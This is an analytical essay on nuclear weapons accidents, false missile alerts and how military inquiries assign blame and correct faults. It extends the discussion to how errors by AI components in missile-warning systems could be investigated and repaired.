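On the evening of 18 September 1980, maintenance workers were servicing a Titan II, a large land-based missile, in its silo near Damascus. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015), they forgot the proper wrench and picked up an unauthorized one being used as a doorstop. Its socket fell off, dropped down the launch tube and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the launch complex, and about 1,400 people left the surrounding area. At about 3 a.m. the fuel exploded and blew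 the 9-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate, but the explosion killed one airman, David Livingston, and injured 21 other people.

The Air Force traced the accident to the wrong tool and the dropped socket. In Schlosser's account, it disciplined the airman who dropped the socket for dereliction of duty and reprimanded Jeff Kennedy, a technician who had gone back into the complex without permission to read the pressure in the missile's tanks. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* reports that in May 1981 Kennedy and five other men, including Livingston, received medals for heroism during the accident.

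The official finding was true, since the socket would probably not have fallen from the right tool. But it did not explain why one dropped socket could destroy a missile, or why Titan sites had so many other accidents. *The Broken Arrow Project*, a history of nuclear weapons accidents, describes corroding seals that leaked more as the missiles aged. The Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, roughly one every two years for each of the 54 missiles in service, though many were probably minor. In 1978 a leak of oxidizer, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, killed two airmen in Kansas. Punishing the man with the wrench could not stop seals from leaking on the other missiles, the last of which stayed in service until 1987.

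### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than a few missiles, and ground radars later confirmed he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. The Register (2013) explains that the computer was supposed to filter out such reflections, but its developers had not set the parameters correctly.

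Petrov's superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly, according to press reports collected by the National Security Archive. They eventually reprimanded him for errors in his logbook rather than for his handling of the alert. By his own account, he could not write in the log because he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He also missed a promotion. He explained that if the military had decorated him, "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the people who had developed the system.

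No published Soviet document confirms this motive, and an officer with a stalled career may be inclined to suspect one. But Petrov did not generally overstate his role. In a 2004 interview that Russia Matters quotes, he said foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment." His explanation also fits the odd choice of offence, since the paperwork was the only part of that night the military could hold against him without discussing the satellites.

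The technical inquiry went further than the disciplinary one. Engineers identified the reflections and reportedly reduced the problem by checking the data against those from a satellite in a different orbit. The Soviet Union seems to have repaired the fault, but no developer or official is publicly known to have been held responsible for putting the system on duty with that fault the year before. Other duty officers, if they heard about the case, would have learned that a correct judgment did not protect them from discipline.

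### Minot to Barksdale, 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber to be flown to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next day. About 36 hours passed before a crew there noticed the nuclear warheads.

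Air Force investigators reported in October that the airmen had stopped following required procedures and that standards had eroded at the two bases. The Air Force relieved four commanders, including the head of the bomb wing at Minot, and withdrew the nuclear certification of 65 airmen. Blame extended beyond the operators, since the penalties reached colonels who had never touched the missiles.

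Outside panels still found problems well beyond the two bases. A Defense Science Board panel under retired general Larry Welch reported in February 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had declined markedly since the end of the Cold War. Later that year a task force under former defense secretary James Schlesinger reached a similar conclusion. By then investigators had also looked into a second error, in which the Air Force had shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan in place of helicopter batteries. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads.

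These panels probably went further than the first investigators because their members had not approved the arrangements at fault and could examine more than two bases. The conditions they described continued after the punishments of October 2007. Responsibility for nuclear bombers and missiles stayed split between two commands until the Air Force created Global Strike Command in 2009.

### The BrahMos launch, 2022

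On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials cited in The Wire's *India needs to come clean on accidental firing of missile* said it flew for less than four minutes, half of them over Pakistan, before it hit a wall in the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead, but Pakistan could not have known that while it was in the air.

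Two days after the launch, India's defence ministry first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). Defence Minister Rajnath Singh then ordered a review of procedures but assured Parliament that the missile system was "very reliable and safe" (Deccan Herald, *India orders review of SOP for operating, maintaining and inspecting missiles*). The court of inquiry was still at work at the time. In August the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedure and that the government had dismissed them.

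More details came out because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* describes the Air Force's reply. A convoy was due to move as part of an inspection, and its commander had not made sure the crew disconnected the combat connectors, which link the missiles to the launcher's junction box. The crew knew the connectors were attached but did not stop the launcher's commander from firing. The inquiry heard 16 witnesses and put the loss at about 249 million rupees, or about $3 million.

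Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, says he followed the procedure and could not have prevented the launch. He blames an air commodore and a squadron leader, who he says overrode safety messages on the screen and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The Air Force calls his claim that he could not have intervened "completely false" and says the air commodore was not responsible for the unit's operations.

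A trial could have tested these two versions, but the government avoided one. It ended the officers' service under the "President's pleasure" clause, a power to dismiss without trial that the Air Force had not used for 23 years. In its reply, the Air Force argued that a court martial was inexpedient because other countries wanted to know the practical details of the launch, and that ordinary dismissal proceedings would have made secrets public. According to Oneindia's *BrahMos missile landing in Pakistan*, Sharma's lawyer called the clause a camouflage and said a trial would have shown what really happened.

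The case has moved slowly. In March 2023 the Delhi High Court refused to suspend the dismissal while it considered Sharma's petition, and the pleadings were complete by May 2024. In the latest available order in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025), dated 7 April, the judges noted that neither side had filed written submissions and postponed the case until 4 September 2025. It is unclear whether they have ruled since.

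Another case may help Sharma. In April 2026 India's Supreme Court set aside the 1993 dismissal of another Air Force officer, whose commanding officer had received a much lighter penalty over the same events. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court orders farewell for IAF officer dismissed in 1993* reports that the judges held that a subordinate must not suffer the harshest punishment for obeying a superior's wrongful order while the superior gets off lightly. Sharma would first have to show that a superior was at fault, which the Air Force denies.

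The most important question for preventing another launch is why the launcher could fire a live missile during an inspection. If Sharma is right about the warnings, the software detected the danger but did not prevent the launch. A lock that blocked firing would have been a stronger safeguard than a warning or a rule about connectors. The Air Force has not said whether the inquiry considered one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government corrected anything beyond the procedures it promised to review.

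### When blame is fair

Military officers have good reasons to punish people who break nuclear safety rules. Most crews will never see the accident a rule is meant to prevent, so experience won't teach them to respect the rule and may teach them that skipping it is harmless. Discipline gives them another reason to comply. An inquiry that attributes everything to "the system" can also let individuals off too easily, including the senior officers who ran that system. And a commander must decide immediately whether someone can keep handling weapons, well before any inquiry reports. Withdrawing a certification can be justified as a precaution even if the person did nothing wrong, but a reprimand requires a finding of fault.

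James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, set out a series of questions for deciding when punishment is fair. An investigator first asks whether the person intended the harm, or was drunk or drugged. The investigator then asks whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule and, if so, whether the rule was available, correct and workable. Next, the investigator applies the substitution test, asking whether someone else with the same training, in the same position, would have done the same. If so, punishing this person will not make the next one safer. A history of unsafe acts counts against the person. Safety researchers say an organization has a just culture if it draws such lines and protects people who make honest mistakes.

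Petrov's reprimand fails these tests, because hardly anyone could have kept a log with both hands full during an attack warning. The Damascus airman used an unauthorized tool, so some penalty was defensible, but its severity should have depended on whether other crews did the same.

The Minot event was close to a substitution test. The crews who removed, towed and loaded the missiles all failed to verify the warheads, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under the wing that held the dummies. If each of these four checks failed independently one time in 100, all four would fail together only once in 100 million movements. A shared habit that weakened all four checks is a much more likely explanation, and punishing individuals does little to change such a habit.

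Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who wrote *Just Culture* (2007), doubts that any set of questions can settle the matter. Terms such as "knowingly" and "workable" need interpretation, so he thinks the important question is who decides. He wants organizations to leave that decision to people without a stake in the outcome, and to ask who was hurt and what they need before asking which rule somebody broke.

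Dekker's argument is persuasive about Petrov and about Sharma, whose own service judged the case and then argued against a public trial. It is less useful to a commander who has to act the same day. Reason's questions are more helpful in that situation, provided someone outside the unit reviews the answers.

### The moral crumple zone

Automation adds another reason to blame the person nearest the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, where official accounts stressed operator error. The operators had believed that a valve was closed because of a control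 panel light that showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

A clear recent example comes from road transport. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Federal investigators criticized Uber's weak safety oversight, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but she was the only person a court punished.

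A warning crew with an AI component would be in a similar position. Under Strategic Command's 2011 definitions, the component's mistake could be recorded as the operator's, even if he had only seconds to decide and a confidence score to go on. Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had a comparable problem.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they did not specify how much time or information those people must have. Human checks are still valuable, as Stanislav Petrov showed in 1983 when he judged a Soviet warning of incoming missiles to be false. But an inquiry that treats an operator's presence as proof of control will hold the operator responsible for errors he had no real chance to catch.

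### What an inquiry into an AI error would need

Investigators could look beyond the operator only if the command had kept the right evidence. They would need four things.

1. **Logged inputs.** These are the sensor data that the component received, with exact times, including data on tracks that it removed. The log should also preserve the operator's screen as it was at that moment, because a replay of the model alone cannot show what the operator could have known.
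2. **The exact model version.** This covers the trained model, the code that prepared its data, the thresholds that turned its scores into alerts, and the hardware it ran on. Continuous updates could replace any of these before the inquiry starts.
3. **A replay of the event.** Investigators run the logged inputs through the same version to see whether it repeats the error. If it does not, they can look for faults in the data links, the timing or the display.
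4. **Tests on near variants.** Investigators change the inputs slightly and record when the error appears and disappears. This shows whether they have found a freak case or a general weakness.

The fourth item is the one most likely to lead to a root cause. If a modern classifier had raised the 1983 alarm, investigators could vary the angle of the sun, the height of the clouds and the satellite's position in thousands of simulated cases. If the errors clustered around certain sun angles, investigators could identify the problem even if nobody could read the model's internal rules. The method depends on realistic simulations, though, and unfamiliar natural signals are the hardest to simulate.

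No public American rule requires a warning unit to keep all four. Storage would be a burden, since infrared satellites produce huge amounts of data. A unit could limit it by keeping everything for a few weeks and then saving only data from around known launches, alerts and a random sample of removed tracks.

### Why a person is the easier finding

An AI component might not repeat its own error. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that do many sums in parallel may add the numbers in a different order each time. The difference is usually harmless, but it can move a track across a threshold if the track lies almost exactly on it.

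Generative models vary much more. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model the same question 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. They traced most of this variation to changes in how many requests the computer was handling at once, and showed that engineers could remove it, though doing so slowed the model. A military buyer could therefore demand reproducible outputs.

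A replay can mislead investigators when an error is intermittent. Suppose a component makes a certain error on one run in 100 with the same inputs. If investigators replay the event 20 times, there is an 82% chance that every run will come out right. They might then conclude that the machine works and that the operator must have misread it. They would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. They cannot replay the operator's part in the same way, because the operator remembers the event.

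The opacity of neural networks makes this worse because nobody can search their millions of learned values for the wrong one, as an engineer could with the parameters of the Soviet filter. Some tools are meant to show which parts of an input drove a network's decision, but they can give false reassurance. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several in 2018 and found that some produced much the same picture after they scrambled the network's learned values. Those tools' output barely depended on what the network had learned, so it could not explain the network's mistakes.

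Operators are also easier to fault because they have a written procedure, which investigators can compare with their logs and testimony. A classifier usually has only an accepted error rate. If officials approved a filter that wrongly removes one launch in 1,000, its builder can describe any single miss as normal performance. No component has failed and no engineer has broken a rule, so the operator's departure from the checklist may be the only breach investigators can find.

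Investigators can avoid stopping at the operator by treating the system's approval as part of the event. They can ask who accepted the error rate, whether the tests resembled the conditions of that day, and whether anyone had told the crew where the filter was weak. They can look for answers in test reports and approval signatures, even when they cannot interpret the model itself. These questions also lead to the contractor and the senior officers who bought the system, and in a secret programme these people may also decide what the inquiry can see.

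## Correction: why known faults stay unfixed

Organizations can leave a danger in place even after an inquiry finds the root cause of a near-miss, because a repair costs money, takes equipment out of service, or implies that somebody approved a bad design. NORAD changed its warning system within months of the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. In those same years, engineers at Sandia were warning about the safety of a missile, but it stayed on alert bombers until 1990.

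### The alert of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and appeared on screens at several command posts. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

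Robert Gates, who was then on the White House staff, later wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Jimmy Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates dates this to November 1979, but other accounts put that alert in mid-morning, Washington time. He may have been thinking of the June 1980 alert, which came at 2:26 a.m.

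Pentagon officials told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which put the blame on one careless person. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this simpler account a distortion. Staff were testing the computers with attack-simulation software, which somehow passed into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly.

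When Senator Hart asked on a visit why such tests ran on live warning computers, his briefers said that NORAD had seen the problem before the alert and requested a separate computer for testing, but that the request had failed for "lack of funds". After the alert, the Air Force built a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

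In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, still did not know whether a person or a computer had caused the alert, but he assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. The next false alert, a minor one, came on 28 May.

### The alerts of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), bomber crews then ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed missiles as well.

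Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference automatically triggered further precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

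Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's warning data into messages. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly changed some zeros to twos, so 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

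To find the fault, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on 3 June. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and false missile counts again reached Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The command posts had kept a telephone line open since the first alert, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that some bomber crews still started their engines. The duty officer's instructions at the time were to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. NORAD switched to its backup computer only after this second alert. It is unclear why it did not do so before trying to reproduce the fault.

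### How good the repairs were

Besides replacing the chip, NORAD switched to filler messages that contained no missile counts. It added software that traced each message through the system to check that the message had not changed, a display that showed NORAD what it was sending, and an alarm that sounded if a real warning message went out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

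These changes would catch a corrupted missile count whatever had caused it, which was important because engineers were never certain the chip was at fault. Four groups of specialists examined whether tarnish on its pins was to blame, and all ruled it out. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

This is the strongest public case of learning in American nuclear warning. Outside specialists joined the investigation, and the correction included the message design that had let one cheap part raise an alarm. The test facility began working on 29 September 1980, less than a year after the November alert. But the March safeguards dealt only with test data, so they did not prevent the June alerts, in which the numbers came from the communications equipment. If investigators had asked in November how false data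 of any kind could reach a command post, they might have found the weak message design before June.

It is harder to tell how well the June repairs worked. Before then NORAD had kept no records of false messages that its own equipment produced, and its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. If the repairs had changed nothing and the rate was 2.5 a year, there would be an 8% chance of a year with none, and less than a 1% chance of two such years in a row. Two years of records would therefore have given a fairly clear answer, but no such figures are public. Bowsher, the head of GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the alerts but that "false events have not stopped". He did not give their number or causes.

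Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and that in a real sense the whole system had worked because people caught the machine's error. Sagan saw the same events as evidence of deeper faults in the design of the command system, which officials avoided addressing by blaming a cheap chip. The senators did ask whether the officers who handled false data so well could have recognized a real attack that arrived in the middle of it. Better message checks make that situation less likely, but do not show how crews would cope with it.

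### The warning computers

The government granted approvals for the test facility in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. It took far longer to replace the main warning computers, which GAO had criticized since 1978.

In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD should use the military's standard command computers. These were not designed to process warning data as it arrived, so NORAD had to write complicated software to compensate. By 1978 NORAD had put off 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity.

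Hart and Goldwater blamed the federal rules for buying computers, which they said guaranteed delay. GAO instead blamed unsuitable computers and divided management, with eight contractors answering to four Air Force offices. NORAD had finished the buying stage in a normal 34 months, but then needed about ten years for the installation, software and testing that usually took two and a half. Neither side was disinterested. The senators had heard mainly from officers and officials who had to work under the rules, while GAO was answering a request from Jack Brooks, the congressman after whom the buying law was named. GAO's explanation is more convincing because its figures show that the delay came after the buying stage.

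The date for new computers kept slipping. In 1982 the Pentagon told Congress that it would replace them by 1987, but by Bowsher's testimony in 1985 the date was 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years, no phase of the five modernization programmes was in operation. GAO (1991) reported that the Air Force had understated the cost to Congress by at least $360 million and was deferring requirements to stay within its short-term budget and schedule. In 1982 Brooks's committee had asked for quarterly progress reports. The Pentagon called that "a little much for us to do", and Bowsher found no evidence that it had sent any.

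### Sandia's warning about older bombs

In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the general in charge of weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission. He said that engineers had designed most aircraft bombs then in service for storage in bunkers, although bombers had carried them on alert since the early 1960s. The letter appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985).

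Fowler described three weaknesses in the existing safety devices: they might not stay in a safe state during an accident, electricity could get around them through charred plastic or melted solder, and stray voltages could operate them. He recommended that the military retire seven types of weapon or refit them with better devices. One was the warhead of the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM), a nuclear missile carried by bombers, which had entered the stockpile only two years earlier.

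Sandia already had better devices. Its new design uses two "strong links" to keep electricity away from the detonators. One closes only when the crew enters a code, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would in a real flight. In a fire, a nearby "weak link" fails and permanently breaks the circuit before the heat can damage the strong links. The first bomb with this system entered the stockpile in 1977.

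These devices could not stop a fire from setting off a warhead's ordinary explosives, which could scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion. The laboratories had developed an explosive that was much harder to set off by accident, but it contained only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it made warheads heavier.

On 15 September 1980, three days before the accident at Damascus, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks in North Dakota caught fire with SRAMs and hydrogen bombs on board. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons for about three hours, until a firefighter got into the aircraft and shut off the fuel. The Air Force kept the SRAM on alert for nearly ten more years.

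### Who resisted, and what competed for the money

Some of the first resistance came from Sandia. In Schlosser's account, Bob Peurifoy persuaded Fowler of the danger, but other vice presidents were indifferent or hostile when they heard the case in February 1974. They said a refit would suggest that Sandia had been wrong about safety for years. They also did not want to spend research money on bombs already in service when new weapons could eventually replace them.

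Peurifoy himself accepted part of this argument. In November 1977 he wrote that if the pressure for new weapons faded, Sandia would have to refurbish much of the existing stockpile, but that new weapons would avoid "having to divert resources to update less capable, existing weapons". Waiting for a replacement was reasonable if the replacement arrived. A plan from the same month relied on a new bomb, the B77, to replace an older one between 1982 and 1985, but the government cancelled the B77 at about the time of the plan because of its cost. It also cancelled the SRAM's successor in 1991.

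The Pentagon controlled most of the money, and the armed services controlled the weapons. In 1979 the Pentagon wrote down a policy that gave production of new weapons priority over safety improvements to old ones. Production and refits drew on the same limited budget, and a new weapon also gave the services more range or explosive power. A refit took a weapon out of service temporarily to protect against an accident that had never happened.

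There was a case for moving slowly. No American weapon had ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968. Peurifoy claimed only that engineers could no longer presume the older weapons were safe, not that they were likely to explode. But Fowler had expected the improvements to take about a decade, so the work should have been nearly finished by the mid-1980s, when it had barely begun.

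### What the Drell panel found

In June 1990, after pressure from the laboratory directors and the press, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM off alert aircraft. Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, for an independent review. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), came out in December.

The panel found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. It quoted an earlier inquiry that called it "distressing" that engineers had identified the technical remedies in 1973 but the government had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups that reviewed the weapon's safety, and most members reported to that service, which gave them a career reason to avoid trouble. The Energy Department, which shared responsibility for weapon safety,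 had left its senior weapons post vacant or only temporarily filled for more than three years.

The panel wanted "red teams" of people from outside a weapon's development team to look for dangers in it and take unresolved disputes directly to the two responsible departments. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon's supporters would have to show that it was safe. The panel was not hostile to the military, and praised its care in handling weapons. Its recommendation that the laboratories design new, safer warheads would bring them more work, but this does not cast much doubt on the panel's dates or its account of the safety groups.

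*Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 review by the Los Alamos Study Group, reported that the panel's safety concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the government had retired the weapons. The end of the Cold War made retiring them much easier. The panel had also questioned the warhead of the new Trident II submarine missile, which used ordinary explosives close to a rocket motor that could detonate. It suggested using a pause in production to consider a redesign. The Navy kept the design, and when the government refurbished the warhead three decades later, it again used ordinary explosives.

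The speed of repair varied a great deal, even within the warning system.

| Known fault | Early warning | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on live warning computers | Before November 1979 | Separate facility, September 1980 |
| Filler messages in attack format | June 1980 | New format, by October 1980 |
| No uninterrupted power for warning computers | Late 1970s | Due for completion in November 1985 |
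| Unsuitable warning computers | 1978 | Not replaced by 1991 |
| Weak safety devices on the SRAM | November 1974 | Off alert, June 1990 |

The quick repairs cost little by military standards, took no weapon or sensor out of service, and followed alerts that made the news. There are too few cases to separate the effects of these factors. Publicity clearly mattered for the test facility, since NORAD could not get the money before the alert and got it very quickly afterwards. Some repairs needed no publicity, such as the rapid correction of a serious fault in nuclear artillery shells, which the Drell panel praised.

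### Whether the reviews of 2008 and 2014 changed anything

The panels that followed the Minot flight of 2007 led to some large and visible changes, above all the creation of Global Strike Command. In 2011 another panel under Larry Welch reported improvement but complained that inspections, one remedy for the errors of 2007, had become excessive. Hagel's reviews found the same problem three years later.

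Hagel also described a fault that crews had worked around. The maintenance teams for 450 missiles at three bases shared one set of tools for attaching warheads, which they sent from base to base by courier. By the time he spoke, each base had its own set.

GAO has tracked the 2014 recommendations more closely than anyone has publicly tracked those of 2008. Pentagon analysts counted 175 distinct recommendations, which they split into 247 when more than one service had to act. In 2016 GAO described a tracking system meant to measure both whether a service had made each change and whether the change had worked. Without the second measure, a service could report a new training course as a success without checking whether anyone performed better.

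In 2017 GAO found that the services' records did not always include the measures and milestones needed to judge progress, and that the Pentagon needed a better way to manage the remaining risks. In 2020, more than five years after the reviews, GAO was still asking for better monitoring. Many recommendations had been carried out, so neglect was not the problem. But it is much harder to confirm that a junior officer now feels safe admitting a mistake than to confirm that a base has its own tools.

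### Why a repaired model is hard to trust

Engineers could check NORAD's new filler message by reading it, since a message without a missile count cannot report 200 missiles. They cannot check a machine-learning filter this way. If the filter removes a real launch, engineers usually retrain it with that launch and others like it. Training adjusts many of the model's internal values at once, and the model also uses those values to judge other missiles, so the filter may get the old case right and start making mistakes on others.

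Suppose engineers test a filter on 10,000 recorded launches, and retraining halves the number it wrongly removes, from 100 to 50. But 20 of those 50 are launches that the old version handled correctly, all of the same submarine missile. If the record contains only 40 launches of that missile, the filter's miss rate for it has risen from zero to 50%.

Software engineers look for such damage with regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change. To catch this error, they would have to score each type of missile separately. Even then, the results for rare types would be uncertain. A filter that recognized all 40 launches of one type could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Repeated testing on the same recordings also becomes less informative, because engineers start to choose versions that happen to suit those recordings. Each repair therefore needs to be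 tested on some launches that the developers have never seen.

Frequent repairs increase the risk of introducing new faults. If each update had a 5% chance of adding a serious fault that testing missed, a filter updated monthly would have a 46% chance of acquiring at least one such fault in a year. Updating less often would reduce this risk but leave known faults in place for longer.

A more accurate system can even make a crew perform worse. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who made decisions with the help of an AI system and learned over time when they could trust it. An update that improved overall accuracy could still harm the team's results if it introduced errors in cases where users had come to rely on the system. Warning crews would need to know which kinds of track a new version handled differently, and to practice with it before relying on it.

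The supplier may also control the model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart under the same name, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Part of the drop may reflect a change in which answer the model favoured rather than a loss of ability, but either would have caused the same problem for a customer relying on the old behaviour. A military buyer can avoid such surprises if its contract lets it refuse updates, keep old versions and run its own tests. Otherwise the company that made the error may also be the only one able to check whether it is fixed, a conflict of interest close to the one the Drell panel criticized.

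NORAD's 1980 repairs suggest that a better approach is to add a check outside the component that failed. For example, a simple rule could stop the filter from removing any track that a second sensor had detected. Engineers could read and test this rule, and it would work whatever went wrong inside the model. But it would put some false tracks back on the screen, and it would not help with a launch that only one sensor had detected.

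### Speed and repair

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that pushes the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy treats slow testing and certification as possible obstacles, and provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

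NORAD waited more than a decade for better computers, while a department that can buy and install software in weeks could also replace a bad version in weeks. But a target that counts new deployments gives a programme manager little reason to spend those weeks on regression tests. The strategy covers the whole department, though software on nuclear weapons still has to meet separate certification rules. A missile-warning filter may fall outside those rules, so its testing could depend on the manager and on how much time the crews' commander allows.

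A commander who learns of a fault in a filter can keep using it, rush out a new version, or switch it off until it is repaired. Switching it off is the equivalent of taking the SRAM off alert, and it is the safest choice only if crews can still do the work without the filter. A command could prepare by setting an error rate that would require a shutdown, keeping the older software ready to run, and having crews practise with it regularly. These preparations take money and staff time, and a commander who bought the filter to save both may be reluctant to spend them.

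## Errors by automated and AI systems in war, and what followed

No government has disclosed an AI error in a nuclear warning chain, so the nearest evidence comes from conventional war. Enough is known about three cases to trace each through the learning steps. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report wrongly identified nuclear-weapon components on a Chinese ship. In February 2026, an American missile strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

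All three cases involved American forces, and none of the errors passed through missile-warning sensors or reached a president deciding on a nuclear launch. Only the ship case was a near-miss, while the others killed people, which brought in families, journalists and foreign governments who would never have heard of a harmless error. Accounts of the two recent cases come mostly from unnamed officials, and the military may have held classified inquiries that found and corrected more than outsiders know.

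### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects in the sky by radar, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and path. In automatic mode, the system can launch missiles unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its two crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in May 2004. Investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed without its crew knowing. The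 battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view of the air traffic.

The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had not been trained to recognize false alarms. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

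People reported the Tornado's loss at once, and the Army responded within days, but its response did not prevent White's death. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), batteries had orders after the first shootdown to keep their launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation. One battery was in automatic mode, so its system fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Standby had prevented the computer from launching without human action, but an order that sounded routine removed that safeguard. Perrow would see this as a repair that created a new combination of failures.

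The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review of the Patriot in January 2005. The board praised the system's performance against ballistic missiles and found three main weaknesses: the identification transponders worked poorly, batteries lacked a shared picture of the air traffic, and the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust it. The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

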